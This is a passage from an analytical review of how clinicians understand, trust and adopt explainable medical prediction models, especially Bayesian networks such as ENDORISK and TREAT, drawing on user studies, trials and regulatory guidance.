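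Two of the doctors thought aloud as they worked. One said of the network, "I have to take a course on this." The other could follow the numbers but was confused by lines that seemed to have no arrows or direction. The direction of the arrows is supposed to be the easiest part of a Bayesian network to read, so a clearer drawing might have scored better.

The comparison was also uneven. A SHAP chart shows how much each finding counted for a particular patient. A network diagram shows how all the variables are related, so the doctor still has to work out how much each finding counted. A Bayesian network can also produce a bar chart of the evidence for and against a diagnosis, using the weights of evidence described earlier. Comparing that chart with SHAP would have separated the doctors' opinion of Bayesian networks from their opinion of network diagrams.

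Half of the predictions in the survey were wrong, so it also tested how doctors respond to mistakes. The doctors agreed with 86% of all predictions, rejecting only 11 of about 50 wrong ones and three correct ones. Orłowska suspects that SHAP's clarity may have made wrong predictions more convincing. Her study can't confirm this, because the doctors saw all three displays before they said whether they agreed. The order of the cases may also have encouraged agreement, since every doctor saw five correct predictions before any wrong ones. In addition, some of the wrong predictions were for borderline cases, where either decision might have been reasonable.

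### What the graph leaves unexplained

After a short lesson, most educated adults can tell which variables a network includes and which way its arrows point. That is enough for a chest physician to notice that the lung cancer network has no node for bronchitis. She needs a diagram with visible arrows and someone to tell her what they mean, but she doesn't need a program to explain the network first.

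The graph does not show how much a finding counts, how conflicting findings balance out, or why one disease becomes less likely when a test confirms another. To see these, a user needs an added explanation or software that lets her change the findings and compare the results. Clinicians seem to want this help to be brief. The doctors in the trauma study preferred the first level of the explanation, and those in Pavia preferred the bar chart. Both list the findings for and against a prediction, which SHAP can also do for a black box. A doctor who only wants to know which findings mattered for one patient may therefore find a Bayesian network no more transparent than a well-explained black box.

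None of these researchers tested whether specialists can find and correct a wrong arrow or probability in a network. A direct test would be to plant errors in a network, such as a reversed arrow or a false-positive rate four times too high, and count how many the specialists find. A second group could look for the same errors in a black box with SHAP explanations.

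## What do clinicians ask of a model, and do explanations change their decisions?

The usual argument for giving clinicians a transparent model is that they are responsible for what happens to their patients, even when they follow a computer's advice. A doctor therefore needs to check the advice against what she knows, including facts the model wasn't given, notice when the advice is wrong, and justify her decision to the patient. If she can't see what a prediction is based on, she can only ignore it or accept it without checking. A model whose reasoning she could follow would let her meet these duties, so she would be more willing to use it.

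Whether explanations help clinicians carry out their duties depends on what researchers measure. Clinicians may ask for explanations, and trust a model more after seeing one, without making better decisions. Patients benefit when clinicians rely on a model appropriately, following its advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* cites a review arguing that trust, too, should be appropriate rather than as high as possible. Adoption is a separate matter, because clinicians may routinely use a model they don't understand. Nearly all the experiments on these questions have tested explanations of black boxes, so they provide only indirect evidence about Bayesian networks.

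### What clinicians say they want

In *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Schwartz, George and colleagues (2022) interviewed eight nurses and nine prescribers (nearly all doctors) who had used a live system, CONCERN, at two American hospitals. CONCERN uses patterns in nurses' record-keeping to estimate a patient's risk of deteriorating, because worried nurses tend to check vital signs more often and write more notes. It shows a green, yellow or red circle, and clicking the circle opens a panel showing which kinds of record influenced the colour.

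The clinicians wanted to know why a colour had changed, and some used their own knowledge to dispute the model. One nurse objected to counting how often nurses write notes, because she wrote hers at the end of every shift regardless of what had happened. She could raise this objection, which is the kind advocates of Bayesian networks have in mind, because CONCERN lists the types of record it uses.

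The clinicians judged CONCERN's accuracy mainly by whether the colour matched their own impression of the patient. Their trust grew when it did and often fell when it didn't. This is a poor test, since a warning is most useful to someone who hasn't noticed the danger. Because they knew what went into the score, some nurses had changed their record-keeping, or said they would, so that the colour would match their own view.

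*The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with seven doctors and seven nurses in Australian intensive care. Half asked for explanations that were simple, short and optional. Ten wanted information they could act on, such as a trend in breathing rate, and nine wanted the patient's history taken into account. The clinicians thought explanations would be most useful for complicated patients and for junior staff.

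Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations matter most when a tool is new and less once clinicians have seen it perform well. This is plausible, but the 14 participants were predicting their own behaviour, because none had used an AI-based tool for such decisions. Eleven had used simpler computerised scores, and three worked with paper charts.

In the Netherlands, Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (*Clinicians' Voice*, 2024) showed 11 clinicians three kinds of explanation. One was a bar chart of SHAP values. Another was a counterfactual, which gives the smallest change in a patient's data that would alter the prediction. The third was a set of weighted rules that itself made the prediction, so it was a transparent model rather than a post-hoc explanation.

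Most of the clinicians preferred the bar chart because they could read it at a glance, but its simplicity made some suspicious, and one called it "not believable" for a complex decision. They found the rules more believable, and the rules gave them a sense of control, although two clinicians thought a long list would be too complicated to use on the spot. One clinician said a simple model should always come first, and a complex one should be used only if the simple one wasn't good enough, which is close to Rudin's position.

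Another clinician distinguished trust from responsibility and asked how a doctor could feel comfortable answering for a decision "when it's not your own thought". An explanation doesn't entirely solve this problem, since the doctor may understand the reasons for a model's output without agreeing with them. The worry is greater for junior staff. In *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, 17 of 22 professionals feared that AI would make mistakes with great confidence, and a surgeon said that a junior doctor might not feel able to question those mistakes.

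### When two explanations disagree

Rahman and colleagues also showed their clinicians alerts from a model that predicts a patient's deterioration up to eight hours ahead. Two post-hoc methods explained each alert by listing three factors. For one patient, the first method listed the vital sign that had triggered the alarm at the top, while the second left it out. For another, both methods listed the right vital sign but ranked it differently.

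This did not trouble the clinicians much, as they would examine the patient anyway. One senior doctor said that different evidence often leads to the same conclusion, but that a factor presented out of context could make a clinician less certain. Others favoured whichever explanation matched their own thinking. This preference makes an explanation less likely to correct a clinician's mistake.

Rahman and colleagues used only correct alerts in the exercise, partly to check that a bad explanation would not lead clinicians to dismiss a good prediction. So the interviews don't show how clinicians would respond to a false alarm with a convincing explanation. The clinicians' tolerance also depended on what they were meant to do with an alert. The senior doctor would trust the tool to list which patients to see first but not to choose a drug or its dose.

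### How sure is the model?

Clinicians often ask for a measure of certainty as well as reasons. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023) found that 22 of 23 professionals wanted to know how uncertain a recommendation was, and 21 thought an explanation for the individual patient was important. None of CONCERN's users asked for a certainty score, although when the interviewers suggested one, they agreed it would help.

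The clinicians meant to use ENDORISK, a Bayesian network, also wanted to know how reliable its estimates were. ENDORISK estimates, before surgery, the probability that endometrial cancer has spread to the lymph nodes, and it gave this probability as a single figure. In *Bayesian Networks in Medicine: Presenting Query Response Uncertainty for Decision Support*, Bolt, Berghuis and colleagues (2024) worked out several ways to show how reliable that figure is.

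The clinicians were asking how far off a risk of 2% might be, which is separate from the uncertainty about the patient that the 2% already expresses. The entries in a network's probability tables are estimates, and an estimate from 50 patients is less reliable than one from 5,000. Suppose the 20% false-positive rate in the lung cancer network came from X-rays of only 50 people without cancer. The true rate could plausibly be from 10% to 32%. After a positive X-ray, the patient's probability of cancer would then be between about 3% and 10%, even if every other number in the network were exact.

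Bolt and colleagues do this for all the relevant table entries together. They calculate a variance for the answer from how strongly the answer depends on each entry and how many patients that entry came from. They then fit a beta distribution, which covers only values between 0 and 1, and report the range containing its middle 95%.

They demonstrated the method on a simplified version of ENDORISK with five diagnostic variables, using 328 patients with complete records. It gave these results for three patients:

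| Patient | Risk of spread | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Grade 1 tumour and one other favourable finding | 2% | 0.7% to 4.1% |
| Five findings, some favourable and some not | 66% | 39% to 88% |
| Three findings, two tests still missing | 8% | upper end just above 15% |

Bolt and colleagues used 15% as an example threshold for considering a certain treatment. The 66% estimate is very imprecise, but its whole interval is above the threshold, so the imprecision wouldn't change the decision, though it might for the patient with an 8% risk.

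These intervals reflect only what is known now, and a new test result could move the risk well outside them. The team noticed that doctors could easily misread the upper end as the highest the risk could go after further tests, so they designed another display that shows the new risk for each possible result of a missing test. It also shows which test would change the risk most. They left it to later studies to find out how clinicians read either display.

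The interval is calculated as if the network's graph were correct. If two of the findings are related in a way that is missing from the graph, data from more patients would narrow the interval around the wrong risk. A doctor would therefore be wrong to treat a narrow interval as a sign that the model is right.

### Trust can rise without changing decisions

Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues (2023), in *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, expected doctors to give more weight to advice that came with an explanation. At a hospital in Vienna, 32 doctors read the records of 59 critically ill patients and estimated each patient's chance of surviving in intensive care. For each patient, they then saw an estimate from one of two supposed AI systems, chosen at random, and revised their own. Both systems gave the same preset estimate for a given patient,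 but one added a chart of the most influential factors.

The researchers measured the effect of the advice as

weight on advice = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − advice)

If a doctor starts at 40%, sees advice of 70% and moves to 50%, the doctor has moved 10 of the 30 points toward the advice, which is a weight of 0.33. The median weight in the experiment was also 0.33. It was 0.31 with an explanation and 0.35 without one, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.115). Months later, the doctors who remembered the two systems rated their trust at 7 out of 10 for the system that gave explanations and 4 for the other.

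The values in the explanatory chart were random. The doctors therefore remembered trusting one system more because of a chart that contained no information about the patient. But some had questioned the chart's contents at the time, so a real explanation might have influenced their estimates more.

Wysocki and colleagues tested real explanations with CORONET, a random forest that helps decide whether to admit a cancer patient who has COVID-19. The 23 professionals in the study judged five invented patients with only CORONET's score and recommendation, then five more with two explanations added, a chart of SHAP values and a plot comparing the patient with earlier ones. Trust, satisfaction and self-reported understanding did not change significantly. With so few people, the study could have missed a moderate effect, but Kyrimi and colleagues also found no gain in trust when they explained a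 Bayesian network's predictions to 16 trauma clinicians.

The explanations did seem to affect how long people took. When participants agreed with CORONET, they took a median of 38 seconds with an explanation and 48 without. When they disagreed, they took 84 seconds with an explanation and 61 without, but this difference was not significant. Wysocki and colleagues suspect confirmation bias, in which people accept an explanation quickly because it supports what they already think. Practice could also account for the faster agreement, since the explained cases always came last.

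Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) made the most detailed recent comparison of explanation types in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*. They showed 39 nurses and doctors a neural network's predictions for five patients at high risk of deteriorating. Each prediction came with an attribution (a list of findings with scores, like a SHAP chart), a counterfactual and an if-then rule. The clinicians rated whether each explanation had increased their trust, on a scale from −2 to 2. Attributions averaged 0.54, counterfactuals 0.37 and rules 0.30.

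Attributions also had the most influence on which findings the clinicians considered important, but the task favored this kind of explanation. Clinicians had to rank the five most important findings, and the attribution display listed five to seven findings with a score for each, while the other displays often showed fewer than five. The study had no group without explanations and no patients whom the model had wrongly flagged. Its results give designers a good idea of what clinicians like, and they agree with the Pavia doctors' preference for SHAP, but they don't show which explanation leads to better decisions.

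### Explanations of wrong advice

To measure appropriate reliance, researchers have to include some wrong predictions. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a randomised trial of 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure, first unaided and then with model predictions, some of which came from a deliberately biased model. Half of the clinicians also saw explanations that highlighted the parts of the chest X-ray the model had used.

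Without a model, the clinicians' diagnoses were 73% accurate. The ordinary model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and 4.4 with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 with them, so the explanations recovered about two points of the loss, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Even at the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, they would have recovered only 7.2 of the 11.3 points.

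Some explanations clearly showed that the model was relying on low bone density, which is irrelevant to these diagnoses. Most of the students in the husky experiment noticed the snow, but they had studied machine learning and were judging the classifier itself. The clinicians were diagnosing a patient and may not have been looking for faults in the model, or may not have known how to interpret a highlighted patch of bone.

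Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, used wrong advice about antidepressants. They asked 220 clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, to choose drugs for invented patients. Five experts had rated each drug as a poor choice (0), a fair one (0.5) or the best (1). Clinicians scored an average of 0.36 without advice. With simulated advice from a model, they scored:

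| Explanation | Correct advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| A sentence with no useful content | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Features of the patient's history | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Prescribing rules written by experts | 0.39 | 0.33 |

Clinicians scored 0.26 when wrong advice was explained with a short list of facts from the patient's history, the format clinicians usually prefer. That was significantly below their score without advice, but not significantly below their score with unexplained wrong advice, so most of the harm may have come from the advice itself. They did slightly better when the explanation gave prescribing rules, such as favouring a sedating drug for a patient with insomnia, though this difference could also be chance. A clinician can check such a rule against her own training, as advocates of Bayesian networks want her to do with an arrow in the network.

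Jacobs and colleagues also found that clinicians lost far more by ignoring good advice than by following bad advice, and that none of the explanations changed this. People who argue from responsibility tend to overlook this problem. Two-thirds of the advice was correct, so clinicians who always followed it would have scored 0.67. They averaged 0.36 with the advice, the same as without it.

Giving a reason for advice can make people more likely to accept it, even when the advice is wrong. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that help from a language model raised 46 doctors' accuracy from 71% to 83%. When doctors were wrong and the model was right, they adopted its answer 34% of the time without a supporting citation and 77% of the time with one. When doctors were right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer 92% of the time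 without a citation and 35% of the time with one.

If the citations caused these differences, they made doctors 43 points more likely to accept good advice and 57 points less likely to reject bad advice. They would then improve decisions only if mistaken doctors received correct advice at least a third more often than correct doctors received wrong advice, which is more likely with a more accurate model. A citation gives a doctor a reason to believe an answer but doesn't show how the model reached it, so a fuller explanation might have a different effect.

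Doctors can sometimes cope with poor, unexplained advice. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) asked 228 critical care physicians to choose fluids and blood pressure drugs for patients with complicated sepsis. Always following the model's single recommendation would have given the best treatment in 32% of decisions. Physicians who saw that recommendation chose the best treatment in 56% of decisions, compared with 47% without the model, although this improvement was not significant.

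When the recommendation was poor, many doctors chose a treatment close to it but better, for example with a little more or less fluid. A few wrote that the advice had made them think harder about the patient. Doctors who saw only a list of treatments to avoid chose the best one in 43% of decisions, although Sivaraman and colleagues had expected less direct advice to leave doctors freer to reason. Simple advice that doctors can adjust may therefore be safer than it looks.

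### Where explanations have helped

Some experiments favour explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists diagnosed skin lesions with 79.9% accuracy when they saw only a model's predictions and 82.7% when they also saw explanations. The gain was statistically significant, although only 34 of them improved and 20 got worse. An earlier experiment with 116 participants, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, found that explanations increased trust and confidence but did not significantly improve accuracy.

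In most of these studies, the prediction made a larger difference than the explanation. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. A model's predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding explanations raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain.

*Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* counted 13 studies that compared performance with and without explanations. Explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. The six may have missed small benefits, as small studies often do. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but all the advice in the study was correct, so anything that made participants agree more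 would have improved their scores. *Evaluation of Explainable AI by Medical Experts* (Babakov, Rezgova and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 42 studies and found that few tested for statistical significance and many did not compare the explanation with anything.

Expertise seems to affect how people respond to explanations. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) cites experiments on skin diagnosis in which explanations made lay people more likely to follow a model's mistakes, while experienced doctors were better at resisting those mistakes. Juniors are also less able to tell when an explanation is wrong, which complicates the common view that they need explanations most.

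### Is validation enough?

If explanations do so little to catch mistakes, hospitals might do better to focus on proving that a model works. Alex London, who made the comparison with lithium, takes this position. Yoon, Torrance and Scheinerman (2021) set out his reasoning in *Machine learning in medicine* before answering it. London thinks that people demand explanations from models because they overestimate how well doctors can explain themselves. In practice, doctors' decisions mix anecdote, association, trial results and causal knowledge. He therefore puts repeated testing ahead of interpretability, and warns that an explanation can mislead.

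Yoon and colleagues distinguish knowing why a treatment works from knowing why a doctor recommends it. They concede that this partly supports London, because a successful trial is reason enough to recommend a treatment. But a doctor relying on a well-tested model still couldn't say what about her patient led to the warning, and Yoon and colleagues think clinicians and patients may never trust a model without such reasons.

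Actual use suggests that this is too strong. About a third of the Dutch clinicians said they would trust a device once it had been tested and certified, as they trust laboratory equipment. One CONCERN user didn't mind not knowing the details because the score was only one more piece of information. Others had never understood it, and some of them were annoyed that nobody had trained them. Several hospitals have used TREWS, the sepsis alarm that Agard and colleagues describe as not fully explainable. Brown and colleagues cite a late 2024 survey in which 66% of American doctors said they used some form of machine learning in their practice, though they may not have relied on its predictions about patients.

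Yoon and colleagues have a better argument about bias, since a model can perform well on average and still treat some patients unfairly. Their example is an algorithm, biased against Black patients, that American health insurers applied to millions of people a year. They argue that the researchers who discovered the bias would have found it more easily if they could have read the algorithm. But those researchers found it by testing the algorithm's results on a large dataset, which is a form of the validation that London wants.

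Yoon and colleagues argue that a doctor is more to blame for acting on a model's mistake if she could follow its faulty reasoning than if that reasoning was hidden from her. In their example, a validated model mistakes COVID-19 for a cold, and the doctor sends home a patient who needs a ventilator. In line with this argument, a 2016 amendment to American law exempts much decision-support software from the testing required of medical devices if a professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations.

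Transparency can therefore move responsibility from the developer to the clinician. That is fair if the clinician has the time and knowledge to review the model. But no clinician could check all the tables of a network as large as PATHFINDER during a consultation, and one who used it might still get the blame for an error in them. A clinician who worries about liability could reasonably prefer a certified black box to a readable model that nobody has tested.

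Even when a model has been validated, a clinician must still judge whether it suits the patient in front of her. CORONET's developers had tested it on patients from outside their original data and again on patients with a later variant of the virus. But its recommendations are based only on the severity of COVID-19. Wysocki and colleagues included two patients whom it would wrongly send home, because both needed admission for other reasons related to their cancer treatment. Fifteen of the 23 professionals followed the wrong recommendation for the patient where it came without an explanation, and 11 did so for the patient where it came with one. The explanation may not be why fewer followed it, since the two patients were different.

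A SHAP chart couldn't have shown the clinicians what information the model lacked, because it gives weights only to the information a model uses. A Bayesian network's graph could have shown them the gap if they had thought to look for the missing node, but a line of text beside CORONET's score could have shown it too.

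## What stands between a transparent network and use in a clinic?

Researchers have published thousands of papers on medical Bayesian networks, but hospitals use very few of the networks. Kyrimi, Dube and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian networks in healthcare*, looked for the reasons. From 3,810 papers they selected 116, published between 2012 and 2018, which described 111 systems for supporting medical decisions. They recorded the barriers to adoption that each paper mentioned and any "facilitating factors" that might overcome them.

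They sorted the barriers into six groups and the facilitating factors into seven, one of which is an interpretable, easy-to-use system. The table pairs each barrier with the factors that seem to address it. The last column is a judgement about how much a readable graph could help.

| Barrier | Facilitating factors | Help from a readable graph |
|---|---|---|
| Too little data, or poor data | Better data collection; better software | Little |
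| Clinicians' resistance to new technology | Interpretable, easy-to-use systems; clinicians' involvement | Some, if they object because they can't follow the model |
| Lack of credibility | Clinicians help to build or review the model | A lot, since reviewers can check the arrows |
| No demonstrated effect on care | Studies of clinical impact | None |
| Poor predictions | Internal validation | Some, if it exposes the cause of an error |
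| No evidence that the model works elsewhere | External validation | Some, if it shows which numbers to change |

A readable graph mainly helps with resistance and credibility. According to the review, most of the effort to promote adoption has gone into overcoming resistance, while builders have largely neglected whether their networks change care. The review warns that doctors won't use a system that rarely changes their decisions, however accurate it is.

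The review is based on what model builders wrote, and nobody asked hospitals why they had turned a network down. The builders seldom mentioned barriers to adoption or connected them with remedies. For example, many recommended a user-friendly interface without saying that it might reduce clinicians' resistance. The review suggests that this lack of thought is very likely why so little research reaches the clinic. But a lack of funding for trials could also keep a network out of use, even if its builders had discussed every barrier thoroughly.

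The review may also have missed networks in commercial use, since companies have little reason to publish. It mentions Babylon, a British digital health company that claimed to have the world's largest Bayesian network and collapsed in 2023. It also suggests that customers of the software firm Hugin may be using MUNIN, the network for nerve and muscle disorders.

### Networks that nobody can check

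In a companion review based on the same search, Kyrimi and colleagues examined 123 papers and found no sign that any of the networks was in clinical use. Only 5% of the papers showed that a network worked on patients other than those used to build it. Three papers studied whether a network might change decisions, and none reported a trial of a network's actual effect.

Many of these networks were transparent only in principle. Of the 123 papers, 47% left out the complete graph, and only seven gave all the probabilities. A chest physician who wanted to dispute a false-positive rate, as in the lung cancer example, would usually not have found it in the paper. Kyrimi and colleagues judged only 34% of the networks credible, meaning that their logic was clear and they seemed to describe what they were supposed to. Two-thirds of the credible networks came from expert knowledge.

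As late as 2024, Bolt and colleagues wrote that clinicians did not yet use Bayesian networks widely. *RUBIN* (2026), which presents a general-purpose interface for these networks, attributes their rare adoption to a shortage of practitioners with the expertise to work with them. This explanation is awkward because the networks' main attraction is supposed to be that clinicians can understand them.

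### ENDORISK: from 763 patients to a trial

ENDORISK, the network that estimates whether endometrial cancer has spread to the lymph nodes, has come closer to routine use than most such networks. Surgeons can remove lymph nodes to look for metastases, and patients with metastases benefit from further treatment. But removing nodes can cause lasting harm, and doing it routinely in early-stage cancer does not improve survival. The usual criteria for choosing who needs the operation are a poor guide, because about half of all metastases occur in women classed as low or intermediate risk.

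| Step | Patients | Result for lymph node metastases |
|---|---|---|
| Development, 2020 | 763 from ten European hospitals | Network with nine predictors |
| Norway, 2020 | 446 | AUC 0.82; predictions matched the number of cases |
| Brno, 2022 | 226 | AUC 0.84; 31 cases predicted, 41 found |
| Tübingen, 2022 | 247 | AUC 0.85 |
| ENDORISK-2, 2025 | 581 in Brno, 247 in Tübingen | AUC 0.85 and 0.86 |
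| Dutch implementation study | 735 planned | Recruiting in March 2026 |

The network in *Preoperative risk stratification in endometrial cancer (ENDORISK) by a Bayesian network model* (Reijnen, Gogou and colleagues, 2020) began as a graph based on published studies and meetings with experts. The researchers then ran search algorithms on 500 random resamples of the data and considered adding any arrow that appeared in more than 70% of the resulting graphs. The nine predictors are the tumour's grade, four proteins in the biopsy, two blood tests, a scan and a cervical smear. Only 215 of the 763 women had results for all nine, so a program filled in the missing results.

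With no findings entered, the network gives an 8.6% risk of metastases. For a woman with a grade 2 tumour, the protein L1CAM, raised CA125 and atypical cells in her smear, the risk rises to 77.7%.

Neither the graph nor the calculated risk shows how little evidence some of the network's numbers rest on. In an example from *Explaining Bayesian networks* (Verhoeve, Bueno and Reijnen), a simulated patient's risk falls from about three in four to one in ten if her smear has no atypical cells. Only 27 of the 433 women with a recorded smear result in the original data had such cells. A gynaecologist would probably want to know this before basing a decision about the operation on one smear.

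### How many metastases would ENDORISK miss?

In the Norwegian group, ENDORISK estimated a risk below 5% for 249 of the 446 women. Four of those 249 had metastases, which Reijnen and colleagues report as a "false-negative rate" of 1.6%. The term normally means the share of people with a condition whom a test misses. In this group 52 women had metastases, so the usual definition gives a rate of 4 out of 52, or 7.7%.

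This difference affects the choice of a cut-off. *Implementation of a Personalized Risk Model for Lymph Node Metastasis* (Lombaers, Vrede and colleagues, 2025) reports that Dutch professionals considered 10% a sensible level above which to examine the lymph nodes. Citing the original study, it says that only 4.3% of patients with metastases would be missed at this cut-off. But four of the Norwegian women were already missed at 5%, and a higher cut-off can't miss fewer, so the 4.3% figure can't be right for them.

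The 4.3% is probably the share of women below the cut-off who had metastases, like the 1.6% before it. If so, ENDORISK would have missed about 11 to 14 of the 52 Norwegian women with metastases, or 21% to 27%, because between 249 and 333 women in that group had a predicted risk below 10%. That could still be an improvement on the usual criteria, but a woman deciding whether to keep her lymph nodes should know whether the network misses about one in 25 women with metastases or about one in four.

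### Testing it elsewhere

The two validations from 2022 suggest that ENDORISK ranks patients well in other hospitals. *Improved preoperative risk stratification in endometrial carcinoma patients* (Grube, Reijnen and colleagues, 2022) tested it in Tübingen, where its AUC was 0.85 for metastases but only 0.70 for survival. *External validation study of endometrial cancer preoperative risk stratification model (ENDORISK)* (Vinklerová, Ovesná and colleagues, 2022) tested it in Brno, one of the ten hospitals that had supplied data for the network, and excluded the 150 patients whose data had already been used. Some of ENDORISK's developers took part in both studies.

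In Brno, the ENDORISK network predicted ten fewer cases of metastases than doctors found. The shortfall could be due to chance, but it was concentrated in advanced cancers. Vinklerová and colleagues conclude that ENDORISK is most reliable for women at low risk and needs more training for the others.

They also had to exclude 240 patients, about a third of those remaining, because their records lacked the minimum data. Although ENDORISK can run with missing findings, its developers have tested it only on women with a known tumour grade, at least three of the four proteins and at least one other result. Hospitals that don't routinely measure the proteins would have to start doing so.

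### What would stop doctors from using it

Lombaers and colleagues held eight discussions with 41 Dutch professionals, mostly gynaecologists, between 2019 and 2022. Most thought ENDORISK would help them advise patients. Few of the obstacles they raised concerned whether they could follow its reasoning.

Some obstacles were financial and organisational. Laboratories did not all measure the same proteins, and the extra tests would cost money. A new estimate of risk could also change which hospital treated a patient. General hospitals might lose patients and the income they brought, while specialist centres might receive more patients than they could handle. Hospitals would also find it hard to refer patients to one another if each chose its own cut-off.

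Other obstacles concerned the patient. Many of the doctors did not routinely discuss the risk of metastases, and some expected patients to find the model too complicated or to demand surgery because of a very small risk. The doctors wanted training in how ENDORISK calculates its result. Although ENDORISK is a Bayesian network, they also wanted it to show how much each finding contributed to the result, as SHAP does for a black box.

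The discussions may have made the network look more welcome than it was. Each began with a presentation of the network's results, and the gynaecologist who had started the project attended the first set, where it would have been awkward to tell her that nobody needed the network.

One gynaecologist doubted that ENDORISK was still useful, because surgery had changed. In a sentinel node biopsy, the surgeon removes only the first nodes that a spreading cancer would reach, which does much less harm than removing them all. Brno has offered this biopsy to all its patients since 2019. If checking the nodes is fairly safe, there is less to gain from predicting who can do without it. Other participants thought ENDORISK could still help when the biopsy fails on one or both sides, as it does in 20% to 25% of patients. The surgeon then has to decide whether to remove the remaining nodes.

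The professionals also complained that the network lacked tests that current guidelines recommend. *ENDORISK-2* (2025) adds genetic markers and an ultrasound or MRI measurement of how deeply the tumour has grown into the womb. The AUC barely changed, but hospitals can now substitute the new tests for some of the old ones. That convenience may matter more for adoption than a 0.01 increase in AUC.

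### The implementation study

The next step is to test whether ENDORISK improves care, in a study described in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Individualised Endometrial Cancer Risk Stratification by Bayesian Prediction Model (ENDORISK)*. Two Dutch cancer regions will introduce the network a year apart. Each woman will receive an estimate of her own risk and a treatment plan based on it. The researchers will measure how many women choose to have their lymph nodes examined, how many of those have metastases, how well informed the women feel, how long they survive and what their care costs. The study will last 364 weeks, or seven years, according to DecenTrialz's copy of the registry entry.

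The study is not randomised. Its control group is women who had standard care from March 2022 until the study began. If surgeons later use more sentinel node biopsies, or if guidelines change, the researchers could mistake the effect for ENDORISK's. The study also has no group whose doctors receive the same risk estimates from a black-box model, so it can show whether the network is useful but not whether its transparency made doctors use it.

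The original network's most recent data come from women treated in 2013, and the study is due to end in 2032. A network's builders can add new tests in the meantime, as they did with ENDORISK-2, but each new version must be evaluated again. This delay affects any prediction model, whether or not clinicians can interpret it.

### TREAT and antibiotics

A randomised trial in the 2000s tested TREAT, a network for choosing antibiotics. Doctors often have to prescribe an antibiotic before the laboratory has identified the bacterium. TREAT links a patient's signs and symptoms to the likely infections and bacteria, and links those to the drugs that would work against them. According to Agard and colleagues, it recommended an appropriate antibiotic for 70% of patients, while doctors prescribed one for 57%.

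The trial compared hospital wards that used TREAT with wards that did not, and included 2,326 patients. Appropriate treatment was more common on the wards with TREAT (73%) than on the others (64%). Among patients whose doctors chose one of TREAT's first three suggestions, the figure was 85%. Doctors may have agreed with TREAT mostly in easy cases, so always following it might not bring every ward to 85%.

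*Long-term survival in patients included in a randomized controlled trial of TREAT* (Leibovici, Kariv and Paul, 2013) reports that the trial also found shorter hospital stays and less use of broad-spectrum antibiotics, which act on many kinds of bacteria and encourage resistance. The trial was too small to show whether fewer patients died within a month.

Bacteria and their resistance to drugs vary from place to place, so a network that works in one hospital may recommend the wrong antibiotic in another. Zalounina, Andreassen and colleagues describe how they adapted TREAT to four European hospitals. The Danish company Treat Systems later developed TREAT as a commercial product.

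TREAT therefore had a measured effect on care, which nearly all the networks in the 2021 review lacked. Its trial predates the period that the review covered. A successful trial was not enough to make the method common. In 2025, Agard and colleagues still described the use of Bayesian networks to guide treatment in real time as an emerging field. The trial also did not test whether TREAT's transparency contributed to its success, because it compared wards using TREAT with wards that had no such software.

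### Alerts on the ward

Nurses have used at least one other network on hospital wards. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* (2026), a review of nursing research, describes a Bayesian network that estimates each patient's risk of falling. Nurses received daily alerts that recommended care matched to that risk. Researchers tracked falls and injuries over time on these wards and on similar wards without the network.

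The same review describes two other alert systems that are useful for comparison, although neither is a Bayesian network. One used two machine-learning models to warn doctors of septic shock, but 39.0% of patients received the recommended early treatment with the alert and 38.9% without it. The other used the Epic Deterioration Index, a proprietary score from Epic, whose record software many American hospitals already use. A high score triggered a meeting between a nurse and a doctor. Among patients near the cut-off, this system lowered the share needing escalation of care by 10.4 percentage points.

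Outsiders can't inspect all of the Epic score, so it is the kind of model Rudin objects to. But hospitals could turn it on without installing anything new, and staff knew what to do when it gave a warning. The Dutch professionals wanted the same things from ENDORISK. They asked for a connection to their patient records and a clear guideline. A Bayesian network's developers could provide both, but they would have to do so in addition to building the graph.

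### What American law requires

A hospital can't use a model just because its doctors like it, since many countries regulate diagnostic software as a medical device. In the United States, decision-support software qualifies for the 2016 exemption, part of the 21st Century Cures Act, if it meets four conditions:

- it doesn't analyse medical images, signals or patterns of signals;
- it displays or analyses medical information;
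- it supports recommendations to a health professional, rather than to a patient;
- it lets the professional "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that she need not rely primarily on it.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforces the law, does not require a particular type of model to meet the last condition, although Bayesian networks seem well suited to it. Its 2022 guidance recommends that developers describe in plain language the software's purpose, its inputs, the logic of its algorithm, the data behind it and the results of validation, and that they point out any missing or unusual information about the patient. A company could do all this for a random forest, and could fall short with a Bayesian network if it kept the probability tables secret and did not validate the model.

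According to the guidance, clinicians also can't properly review the basis of a recommendation when they must act urgently. The network for trauma patients, which predicts coagulopathy within ten minutes of arrival, would therefore probably fail the test even if every surgeon could read its graph given enough time.

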